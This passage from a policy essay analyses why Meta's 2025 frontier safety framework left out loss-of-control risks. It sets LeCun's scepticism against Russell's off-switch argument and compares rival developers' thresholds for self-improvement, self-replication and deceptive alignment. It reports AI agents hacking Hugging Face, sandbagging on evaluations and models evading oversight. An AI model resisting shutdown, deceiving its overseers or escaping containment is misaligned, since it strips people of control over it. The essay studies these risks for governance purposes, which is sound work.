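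The later study marked risk modelling more strictly, which also made the omissions matter more. It gave Meta 23% overall for identifying risks, behind OpenAI's 32% and Anthropic's 26%. By then Google DeepMind had added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and its coverage mark had risen to 75%. The same coverage mark would have raised Meta's overall mark by ten points, putting it narrowly ahead of OpenAI.

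The study's most awkward finding for Meta's critics is that the companies that did write about loss of control also scored poorly on measures against it. These measures were the weakest part of the twelve companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, but the team found that it described how a safe model should behave without giving a measurable standard for deciding whether one did. Meta scored 8%, slightly above the median, without discussing the subject. xAI scored 0%, although it described loss of control in its framework as one of the most salient AI risks in the public mind.

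The weak scores make the contrast between Meta and its competitors smaller than the critics' language suggests. A defender of Meta could argue that it lost little by leaving the subject out, since the other companies had mostly promised to do research. But a threshold can be useful before anyone has a good safeguard, because it can require a company to stop.

Meta already had an unusually firm rule for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored this commitment at 50%, which tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for the highest score of any company. The rule would have suited a danger that nobody yet knows how to control. To apply it, Meta would have needed a way to tell when a model had reached the threshold. This was a real obstacle for deceptive models but a smaller one for autonomous replication, which is much easier to test.

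## What Meta's leaders said about misalignment, and whether it explains the omission

Because Meta never explained why it left out loss of control, critics have looked for the reason in what its senior people believed. They have focused mostly on Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published the 2025 framework. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a top computing honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio have since become deeply worried about the technology. LeCun's reasons for not sharing their worry are more detailed than the usual quotations suggest.

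### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument is that people confuse intelligence with wanting power. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and that in some social species intelligence also helped individuals dominate others. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no such instincts unless somebody builds them in. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They gave the example of orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live largely alone, and whose females do not seek dominance.

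LeCun made the same case to the Financial Times in October 2023, calling fears that AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous", Business Insider reported. He told TIME on 26 January 2024 that AI systems would be subservient to people because people set their goals. He said a company would be stupid to build a wish to dominate into its AI, and that nobody would buy the product.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already replied to LeCun in public soon after the 2019 article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange. Russell agreed that a machine has no natural lust for power, but argued that it doesn't need any. He gave the example of a robot that cares only about fetching coffee and has a button that would switch off a human who might otherwise switch off the robot.

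Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and the human will switch it off before it delivers with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. However small *p* is, a robot that only maximises its score will press the button. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals can all give a system a reason to keep itself running and to gain power.

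Zador objected that a robot attacking people to protect a cup of coffee would risk retaliation. He added that a robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation would have plenty of other options, such as putting an impenetrable barrier around its off switch. Russell answered that an off switch nobody can reach is one of the things he wants to prevent. Russell's argument is stronger here, because a system that blocks its own off switch has already escaped human control, even if it harms no one and doesn't seek dominance.

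LeCun did not really dispute the logic. He said it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it bad objectives and no safeguards. His optimism therefore depends much more on the quality of the safeguards than on the example of orangutans.

### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun proposed writing the safeguards into the machine's objective. In the coffee example, the designer could subtract a penalty *c* whenever the robot disables a human. Pressing the button would then score 1 − *c*, so the robot would leave the human alone if *c* was larger than *p*. LeCun thought this so obvious that he compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes.

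The fix works only for the action the designer thought of. If the robot can also lock its off switch in a cupboard without penalty, doing so brings its expected score back to 1. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to add each one explicitly, and that companies had strong reasons to make money from AI before they got it right.

LeCun expected designers to miss things, so he wanted a way to add terms to a system's objective when bad behaviour appeared. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the system's handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting its code. He thought this would be easier than governing people, because laws and schooling only influence a person from the outside, whereas engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

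He gave the example of Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought the same history proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were partly right, since Facebook did choose a bad objective and did correct it. But its engineers were correcting software that couldn't resist them. People who worry about loss of control have in mind a system that can, so the Facebook case does little to address their concern.

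If the safeguards failed, LeCun would rely on other machines to stop a rogue one. In 2019 he claimed that a machine built only for that purpose would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He told TIME in 2024 that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", much as societies have police and armies. This assumes that the defenders notice the problem in time and that their machine is trustworthy. Bengio took Russell to be worried about the second assumption, since a misaligned defender would have weapons.

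LeCun also suggested that if an AI system became too clever for people to set its objectives, another equally powerful system could set them. Bengio replied that when researchers train one network to judge another, the judge tends to be biased, and that optimising a system against a judge that never changes does not work. He saw this as a reason for more research, and said he could not completely rule out AI that would foil human attempts to set its objectives.

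Bengio thought the two sides differed partly in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not risk human survival even at those odds. Bengio has since become more hopeful. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he is now very confident people can build AI without hidden goals, using an approach called "Scientist AI" that he is developing at his organisation LawZero. He and LeCun are closer than their reputations suggest, since both think a safe design is possible. But Bengio also thinks very powerful AI could cause catastrophe, including loss of control, if companies build it some other way.

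LeCun's argument calls for safeguards. A carmaker that thinks brakes are easy to build still has to fit them and check that they work. If Meta agreed with LeCun, it could have specified in its framework which safeguards its models needed and at what level of ability. His view might explain why Meta's staff weren't alarmed by misalignment, but it does not justify having no rule about it.

### Language models as a dead end

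LeCun has a separate reason for not fearing today's systems. He told TIME that large language models, which learn mainly from text and power chatbots, "are not a path towards human-level intelligence". He said they can't really reason and can't plan anything they haven't been trained on.

He supported this with a calculation. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, at roughly two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes per second:

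16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 20,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore taken in more than fifty times as much data through sight alone. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from experience of the physical world and that no amount of text can replace it.

TIME's interviewer objected that text contains the accumulated knowledge of humanity, while a toddler's eyes mostly supply basic facts about space and objects. Counting bytes also exaggerates the difference, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. Even if LeCun is right about what text can teach, the limits he describes matter less than they seem to for the risks that Meta left out. A model that is very bad at physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, could still be very good at stealing passwords, and it wouldn't need to touch a physical object to copy itself from one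 server to another.

LeCun has kept to his main claim. *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (French Tech Journal, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he argued the real breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that can find their way around the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that current AI only replays knowledge that humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is significant because AI research consists largely of those two things, and a model trying to escape from its developer would need to be good at software. LeCun still dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity.

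Neither Hinton nor Bengio claimed in 2023 that existing systems were about to take over. Digital Trends reported that when CBS asked Hinton about AI wiping out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable." Bengio thought existing systems were nowhere near that dangerous but found the next few years too uncertain. Such uncertainty is a better argument for a threshold than for a ban. If LeCun is right, Meta's models will never reach the threshold and the company will have done some unnecessary testing.

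### Whether it was too early

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous AI of any real intelligence, he and the other participants were "arguing about the sex of angels", a phrase for a pointless theological dispute. He told TIME in 2024 that researchers would have to build AI as intelligent as a cat before they got anywhere near human intelligence, and that even cat-level AI was very far off. Engineers usually learn how a machine fails by building it, and LeCun noted that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

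Bengio agreed with him that nobody knew what strengths and weaknesses future AI would have. But he thought "it is not too early to start thinking about these issues", and he wanted more research on teaching values to machines and on public policy.

By February 2025, Meta could not easily have used LeCun's objection to defend its framework, because the framework already set thresholds for weapons abilities that Meta's models did not have.

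LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. In 2024 he ridiculed the idea that someone would switch on a gigantic computer and it would take over the world a minute later. In Seoul he said that an AI with superpowers could not appear suddenly because AI is developing bit by bit in many fields, and that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet. If he is right about the pace, thresholds should work fairly well, because testers can watch weaker models approach them. The obvious reason he might be wrong is that automating AI research could make progress much less gradual. By the summer of 2025, Meta was claiming to see the start of this automation.

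### What Zuckerberg and Clegg said

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, never shared LeCun's view of where the technology was heading. In January 2024 he announced that Meta would make artificial general intelligence one of its central goals. LeCun told TIME that he hated the term and that it was "a battle I've lost".

Zuckerberg discussed misalignment in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he distinguished intentional harm from unintentional harm. He included in the second category the worry that models might copy themselves or pursue a goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers, which he presented as a futuristic scenario. He argued that open-source AI should be safer in this respect because more people can inspect it. Meta's chief executive therefore knew about autonomous replication, and had an answer to it, seven months before the company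 published its framework. His answer is incomplete, since being able to inspect a model doesn't help anyone recall its copies, but the framework contains no argument of this sort.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, held a view closer to LeCun's. He told the BBC in July 2023 that warnings about human extinction concerned models that did not yet exist, which could think for themselves and reproduce. He said the models Meta was releasing fell far short of that. In January 2025, about a month before the framework came out, he announced that he was leaving Meta.

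Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025, when he wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He said the improvement was slow but undeniable and that superintelligence was now in sight. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, as Fortune reported. LeCun, who was still Meta's chief AI scientist, would not have agreed that superintelligence was in sight.

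The letter does not name the novel concerns, so it is unclear whether Zuckerberg meant loss of control. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* doubted that he had thought very hard about the technology. It repeated a report that when he tried to recruit researchers, he talked about self-improving AI getting better at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos. But it called the passage about safety a "glimmer of foresight".

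Zuckerberg was more specific a year later, in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He complained that many people developing AI talk about it in terms of doom, and proposed a balance of power as "the foundation of safety". According to Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, he also acknowledged there that increasingly autonomous systems could escape human control. His remedy was to keep several competing AI systems running so that none became dominant, and to devote most computing power to goals that people choose. This is very like LeCun's idea of good AI against bad AI, except that Zuckerberg now openly acknowledged the danger it was meant to protect against.

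On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a few days earlier. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He argued that customers wouldn't want an agent that ignored their instructions, and that a company would be liable for the harm it did. He also wanted labs to use the large majority of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reported his claim that Meta had already committed to this.

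LeCun had made a similar point about customers in 2024 when he said that nobody would buy a machine built to dominate. The argument is reasonable for faults that customers can see, but it doesn't work for a model that hides its aims, or for one kept inside the company to help build the next model.

Zuckerberg gave one example of Meta slowing down by itself, writing that it had delayed the release of Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ABC News describes the delayed product as an AI agent, while Mathur calls it a model. Neither account describes what Meta was fixing. The delay shows that Meta will sometimes put off a release, but Zuckerberg could equally have meant hackers hijacking the agent or the agent misbehaving on its own.

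### LeCun's departure and Wang's arrival

Alexandr Wang left the data company Scale AI to lead Meta's new superintelligence unit after Meta announced a $14.8 billion investment on 13 June 2025, PPC Land reported. Zuckerberg made him chief AI officer at the end of that month. LeCun kept the title of chief AI scientist, but in November 2025 he announced that he would leave, and he later founded AMI Labs, which develops world models. He had spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, according to De Agostini (2026) in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*.

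Wang, Meta's most senior AI executive, talks about self-improvement very differently from LeCun. When he backed Zuckerberg's September 2026 post, he set out a four-point approach to safety covering alignment, governance, liability and recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* describes recursive self-improvement as one of the areas that could create the greatest risk of losing human control, and reports that Wang said Meta was not prioritising a race towards it. In November 2026 he went further, warning that people probably couldn't control unconstrained self-improvement, a danger the 2025 framework did not mention.

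LeCun's opinion has not changed since he left Meta. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents involving rogue AI agents were "totally preventable". In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face on their own during a test. LeCun blamed the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

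He may be right about the sandboxes. But Russell's robot, too, presses the button because it is doing exactly what it was asked to do. A company that blames the incident on poor containment has good reason to specify how strong containment must be before anyone runs such an agent.

LeCun is more worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. He now runs a smaller competitor and would gain if governments ignored Amodei's warnings, but that doesn't tell us much about his sincerity, because he was saying much the same thing in 2019, when he worked for one of the largest companies.

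### From the statements to the document

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in February 2025 and had been publicly dismissing the risk of an AI takeover for more than five years. Meta's framework of that month had no threshold for loss of control. The next version, published after he left, had one. Meta published both in the company's name, and nothing in the 2025 text shows that LeCun wrote or approved it. In the remarks quoted here, LeCun, Zuckerberg, Clegg and Wang do not mention the 2025 framework or explain why Meta left these risks out. Any claim that LeCun's opinions caused the omission is therefore an inference.

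The inference has some support. In their 2019 article, LeCun and Zador listed "weaponization by bad actors" among the risks worth worrying about and dismissed an accidental takeover by AI. Meta drew much the same distinction in 2025, when its experts considered who might use a model to cause a catastrophe. Its remark about "theoretical risks" is also one that LeCun or Clegg might have made.

But LeCun was also sceptical about some of the risks that Meta included. In January 2024 he called much of the talk about open models helping dangerous people "complete fantasy". He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as showing that current systems did not make it easier to devise biological weapons. A year later, half of the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's framework involved chemical and biological weapons. LeCun had said that future systems were "a different story", so he might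 have accepted those thresholds, but Meta evidently didn't choose which risks to include by how much they worried him.

Other companies that did not employ LeCun also left out similar risks. Cohere excluded self-replication because it considered the research immature, and Meta's experts could have reached the same conclusion. Meta also had a commercial motive, since a threshold for loss of control might have stopped it from publishing a model's weights. Nobody has documented that motive either, and it would also have applied to the weapons thresholds that Meta did include.

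The dates fit several explanations. LeCun left a few months before Meta added loss of control, but by then Meta also had a new head of AI, a closed model to launch, more capable systems to test and new laws to comply with. Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 discussed self-improving AI and novel safety concerns while LeCun was still at the company, yet Meta kept its old framework for another eight months. If the chief executive's concerns took that long to appear in the framework, it is hard to be confident that LeCun's interviews shaped it.

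LeCun probably influenced the framework less directly. He was Meta's best-known researcher and called the danger preposterous, and the company's head of policy thought it was a risk of models that did not exist. A draft covering only misuse would have surprised few people there, and anyone who wanted to add loss of control would have had to argue for it. This is a guess about how companies work, and only the people who wrote the framework could confirm it.

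## How closed developers' policies handled the same risks

Meta's experts may have left these risks out because they thought nobody understood them well enough to set a threshold. Other companies had access to the same research, so their policies are a fair test of that explanation. When Meta published its framework in February 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for AI research automation. They had done less to address self-copying and deception, and they later weakened some of their measures.

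A threshold is useful only if a company can check a model against it and is obliged to act when a model crosses it. Several of the thresholds below meet only one of these conditions.

### Automated AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was still in force in February 2025, set the oldest threshold. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of which was "model autonomy". A model would reach high if it could complete open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a working company codebase that were a significant step towards improving itself. It would reach critical if it could do AI research without human help, for example by finding and confirming a way to get the same results with half the computing power. OpenAI worried that such a model could set off an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement.

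Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, set its threshold at a model that could either do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up "effective scaling". This measure of progress includes better algorithms as well as more computing power. For example, a new training method that makes a model as good as one trained with four times the computing power counts as a fourfold increase.

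It is hard to test whether a model could replace a junior researcher, so Anthropic planned to check first whether the model could complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do this was not ready to replace a researcher, so Anthropic would test for the full threshold only if a model passed this easier test.

The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, issued in February 2025, also set thresholds for machine learning research. By December 2025, when METR compared twelve companies' policies, each of the three companies had two thresholds.

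| Company | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | The model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| OpenAI | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
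| Google DeepMind | The model has sped up AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's second threshold has a built-in delay. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, taking only four weeks. That pace would have to last several months before the threshold was met, and after three months the company would already have built about three new generations of models. The superhuman research agent is meant as an earlier sign, but deciding when an agent counts as superhuman would take a lot of judgement.

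OpenAI and Anthropic both applied their thresholds. In the first launch under its revised framework, OpenAI reported that its safety advisory group had placed o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first research threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold had led to extra work before Anthropic thought any model had crossed it.

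Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, a model can cross it in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or the overall rate of AI progress could double, probably because of automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold:

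Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Two years' progress in one year: 9 × 9 = 81 times

The July revision also covers cases where AI systems keep progress from slowing but don't speed it up. If AI progress would have slowed to fivefold a year with people doing all the research, but AI systems keep it at ninefold, Anthropic would not count this as a doubling because the overall pace hasn't changed. It argues that the trend might simply continue. That is reasonable, but it means AI could do much of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it couldn't yet replace the whole research staff. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

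Anthropic has worked hardest on the definition and still struggles with it, which gives Meta's defenders some support. But the difficulty mostly arose as models approached the threshold. For more than a year, Anthropic had a threshold and could say with some confidence that its models were below it. Meta could probably have done the same in February 2025 with a set of coding tasks.

Meta could have covered these risks while keeping its focus on misuse. METR quotes Google DeepMind as defining the research risk in terms of people misusing models that accelerate AI progress, which could spread other powerful models or lead someone to build them unsafely. In 2023 OpenAI had similarly introduced model autonomy as an ability that would let people run large-scale misuse and evade attempts to shut it down. Both descriptions include the kind of "threat actors" Meta's experts were looking for.

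### Autonomous replication

The closed developers moved towards Meta's position on self-copying. OpenAI's policy in February 2025 was to rate a model critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instructions, or could get its own weights out past the company's existing security. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to switch it off.

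OpenAI had also sketched tests of whether a model could buy server space, find and complete freelance jobs online, or break through any important layer of the defences around its weights. These were only illustrations, and OpenAI wrote "X" in place of many of the success rates. It called its estimates of the risk levels speculative. Still, the tests were concrete enough that another company could have built them.

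Anthropic had already relaxed its own threshold for autonomous replication. Its first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with the test of two-to-eight-hour coding tasks. If a model passed, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were. It now believed that replication at that level did not require ASL-3, the next of its "AI Safety Levels" (sets of security and deployment protections).

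In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* divided the risks into two groups. OpenAI had mature tests and safeguards for the "tracked categories", which were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The "research categories" could also lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. They included autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for these risks, but set no High or Critical levels for them.

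According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Meta's four criteria were much the same. OpenAI evidently thought self-improvement met its own criteria and autonomous replication did not.

OpenAI's definition of replication may partly explain this. The category covers a model that copies itself, resists shutdown, acquires resources and causes severe harm through illegal activity, whether or not anyone told it to. But the model must do this without using abilities from the tracked categories. If it spread by hacking into other people's servers, OpenAI would presumably treat that as a cybersecurity risk. That leaves cases such as a model that pays for its servers through fraud. Meta's list overlapped with replication in a similar way.

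The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he could accept less attention to nuclear and radiological threats, but strongly disliked OpenAI's decision to move long-range autonomy and replication off its tracked list.

Later events support him on long-range autonomy. OpenAI had defined it as carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. In July 2026 its agents did something close to this when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave two reasons for working more urgently on monitoring, alignment and containment: the attack, and preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the critical cyber threshold. OpenAI had a threshold for Astra's hacking ability but none for agents that start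 an attack by themselves, so it was responding to that risk after an attack had already happened.

In METR's December 2025 comparison, only Magic still listed autonomous replication as a separate threat. Magic described its threshold as illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. Google DeepMind did not list replication separately. Meta's lack of a replication threshold was normal by then, but Meta was unusual in not discussing the subject, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their reasons for lowering its priority.

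### Deceptive and misaligned models

Google DeepMind went furthest on deceptive alignment. Its framework had taken an exploratory approach to this risk since the February 2025 version, and METR quotes the wording from version 3, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that September. DeepMind assesses whether a model would be able to work secretly against its developers, not whether it is doing so.

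DeepMind defines two levels of what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches level 1 if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches level 2 if DeepMind can't rule this out even when monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including the scratchpad where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

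This approach avoids some of the difficulty of looking for hidden aims, since a model that can't deceive its overseers can't hide much from them. But a capable model might deliberately do badly on the test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. DeepMind called its levels illustrative, and in April 2026 it added a set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas of its framework.

In February 2025 OpenAI had a rule that dealt directly with propensity, and Meta had nothing comparable. The rule required "dependable evidence" that a model at the critical level, the highest, would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. But it applied only at that level, and OpenAI did not specify what evidence would be sufficient. OpenAI grouped its deception tests under persuasion, with election influence and scams.

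Anthropic had put most of the problem off. Its October 2024 policy gave an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk that might lead the company to refine the framework. Anthropic also expected to require a strong argument about misaligned goals once a model crossed the research threshold, but it would work out the details when a model passed the coding test. In May 2025 it explained that, at its first research threshold, it was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging the company from the inside than about somebody stealing the model. Meta's rules missed this danger from internal models.

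Since February 2026 Anthropic has had a separate threshold for misaligned systems "in high-stakes settings". A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is good enough at acting covertly that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use for their own work.

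At this threshold, Anthropic promises only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in reports that it publishes every three to six months. It also recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to do this itself but does not guarantee it.

xAI did set a number. METR quotes it as willing to deploy a model that lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Anyone can check a model against this threshold, but it says very little about whether people could lose control of the model.

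The defence that these risks were too poorly understood is most convincing for deception. In 2025 none of the three companies had a tested way to tell whether a capable model was deceiving them. DeepMind came closest but was careful not to claim it had one. The companies could still name the problem and work on it in public.

### Required responses and pledges to pause

The research thresholds mattered because crossing them obliged companies to act. Under its February 2025 rules, OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated high or lower. If a model could do AI research by itself, OpenAI would have to reduce the risk before making the model more capable. Meta's rules could have allowed the company to publish the weights of a similar model.

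Anthropic would at least have had to apply its ASL-3 security standard. The standard protects a model's weights against most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against a state that specifically targets the company. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. If it could not meet the standard or find an equally good temporary measure, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

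The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy, which METR quotes, applies once a model reaches a research threshold. DeepMind then has to approve a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally on a large scale. The policy also recommends strong security for the weights, but for a model that can fully automate a research team, DeepMind wrote that the whole field would have to adopt the security level it recommends.

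These measures would have burdened Meta more than its competitors, which could secure a model's weights and still sell access to it. Anthropic noted in its 2024 policy that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the ASL-3 tests against misuse. Similar thresholds could therefore have forced Meta to choose between following its framework and releasing its models openly.

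The closed developers' promises also had exceptions, and these grew. The Frontier Model Forum reviewed them in June 2025. OpenAI's 2023 deployment rule had no exception for what competitors did, but its revised framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other company. Google wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic could also reconsider its safeguards, but promised to remain more cautious than the competitor in question and to push for regulation.

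The Forum understood why companies wanted these exceptions, since a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others carried on. But it warned of "risk creep", in which many companies each add a little risk and the total becomes large.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a more conditional promise. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the new version to strengthen what had worked and make the company more open about its decisions.

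Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations involving a model that crosses its research threshold. If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic says it might also pause in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

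Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. This may be right, but it leaves Anthropic with no commitment to stop in a close race where even one competitor is careless, which is when a commitment would be most needed. Both promises also depend on the research threshold, which is hard to define.

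Meta's 2025 promise to stop development at the critical level was worded more firmly than Anthropic's current promise. Like Anthropic's, though, it depended partly on competitors, and it did not cover research automation or loss of control.

### Twelve developers compared

The table lists what METR found in December 2025. It includes later revisions by several companies, but Meta's entry is still its February framework.

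| Developer | AI research automation | Loss of control, misalignment or replication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Not listed separately |
| OpenAI | Yes | Research categories only |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Misalignment |
| Magic | Yes | Replication |
| Microsoft | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Loss of control |
| xAI | No | Loss of control |
| Meta | No | No |
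| G42 | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No |

Six of the twelve policies covered AI research automation, and two more covered loss of control but not research automation. The other four covered neither, although Nvidia took a model's level of autonomy into account when deciding which risks to consider. Not every listed company had set capability thresholds. METR counted nine that had, and Naver was not among them.

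Microsoft and Amazon both set thresholds for automated AI research, although neither company specialises in AI safety. Microsoft rates a model critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. It sets a lower level for models that can do several days' worth of general work by themselves, or most coding tasks as well as an expert. Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon linked this threshold to the weapons and cyberattacks already on its list, and Meta could have done the same.

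Meta looks more unusual among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum than among all twelve developers. The Forum wrote that its members' frameworks all covered at least two of its three areas of risk. Meta's covered exactly two, leaving out autonomous behaviour. The other five members' frameworks all addressed AI research automation. The best argument for Meta's caution is the lack of established assessment methods, which the Forum acknowledged, but the other five members set a threshold despite it.

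Meta went further than Anthropic on cyberattacks, which its framework covered in detail. In February 2025 Anthropic had no formal threshold for them. It put them on a list of abilities to investigate, because it wasn't yet clear where the threshold should be or what safeguards it would need. Anthropic also left out highly persuasive AI, explaining in a footnote that it did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

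In 2025, the gap between Meta and the three leading closed developers was large on research automation, where they had thresholds that required action and Meta had none. SaferAI's July marks for coverage understate this gap. On replication, the gap was substantial in February, mainly because of OpenAI, and much smaller after OpenAI changed its framework in April. On deceptive models, the closed developers had an early method, a requirement at the highest risk level and some plans, but no reliable test.

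A lack of good tests could justify leaving some of these risks without thresholds. OpenAI's research categories and Anthropic's list of abilities to investigate were designed for such risks. Meta could have made a similar list in February 2025 and still released every model it had planned.

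## Laws and codes that made loss of control a required subject

When Meta published its framework in February 2025, a company could choose which dangers to write about. On 10 July, the European Union's AI Office published a code of practice that limited that choice for companies that signed it. California followed in September with a law that companies could not opt out of.

### The European code

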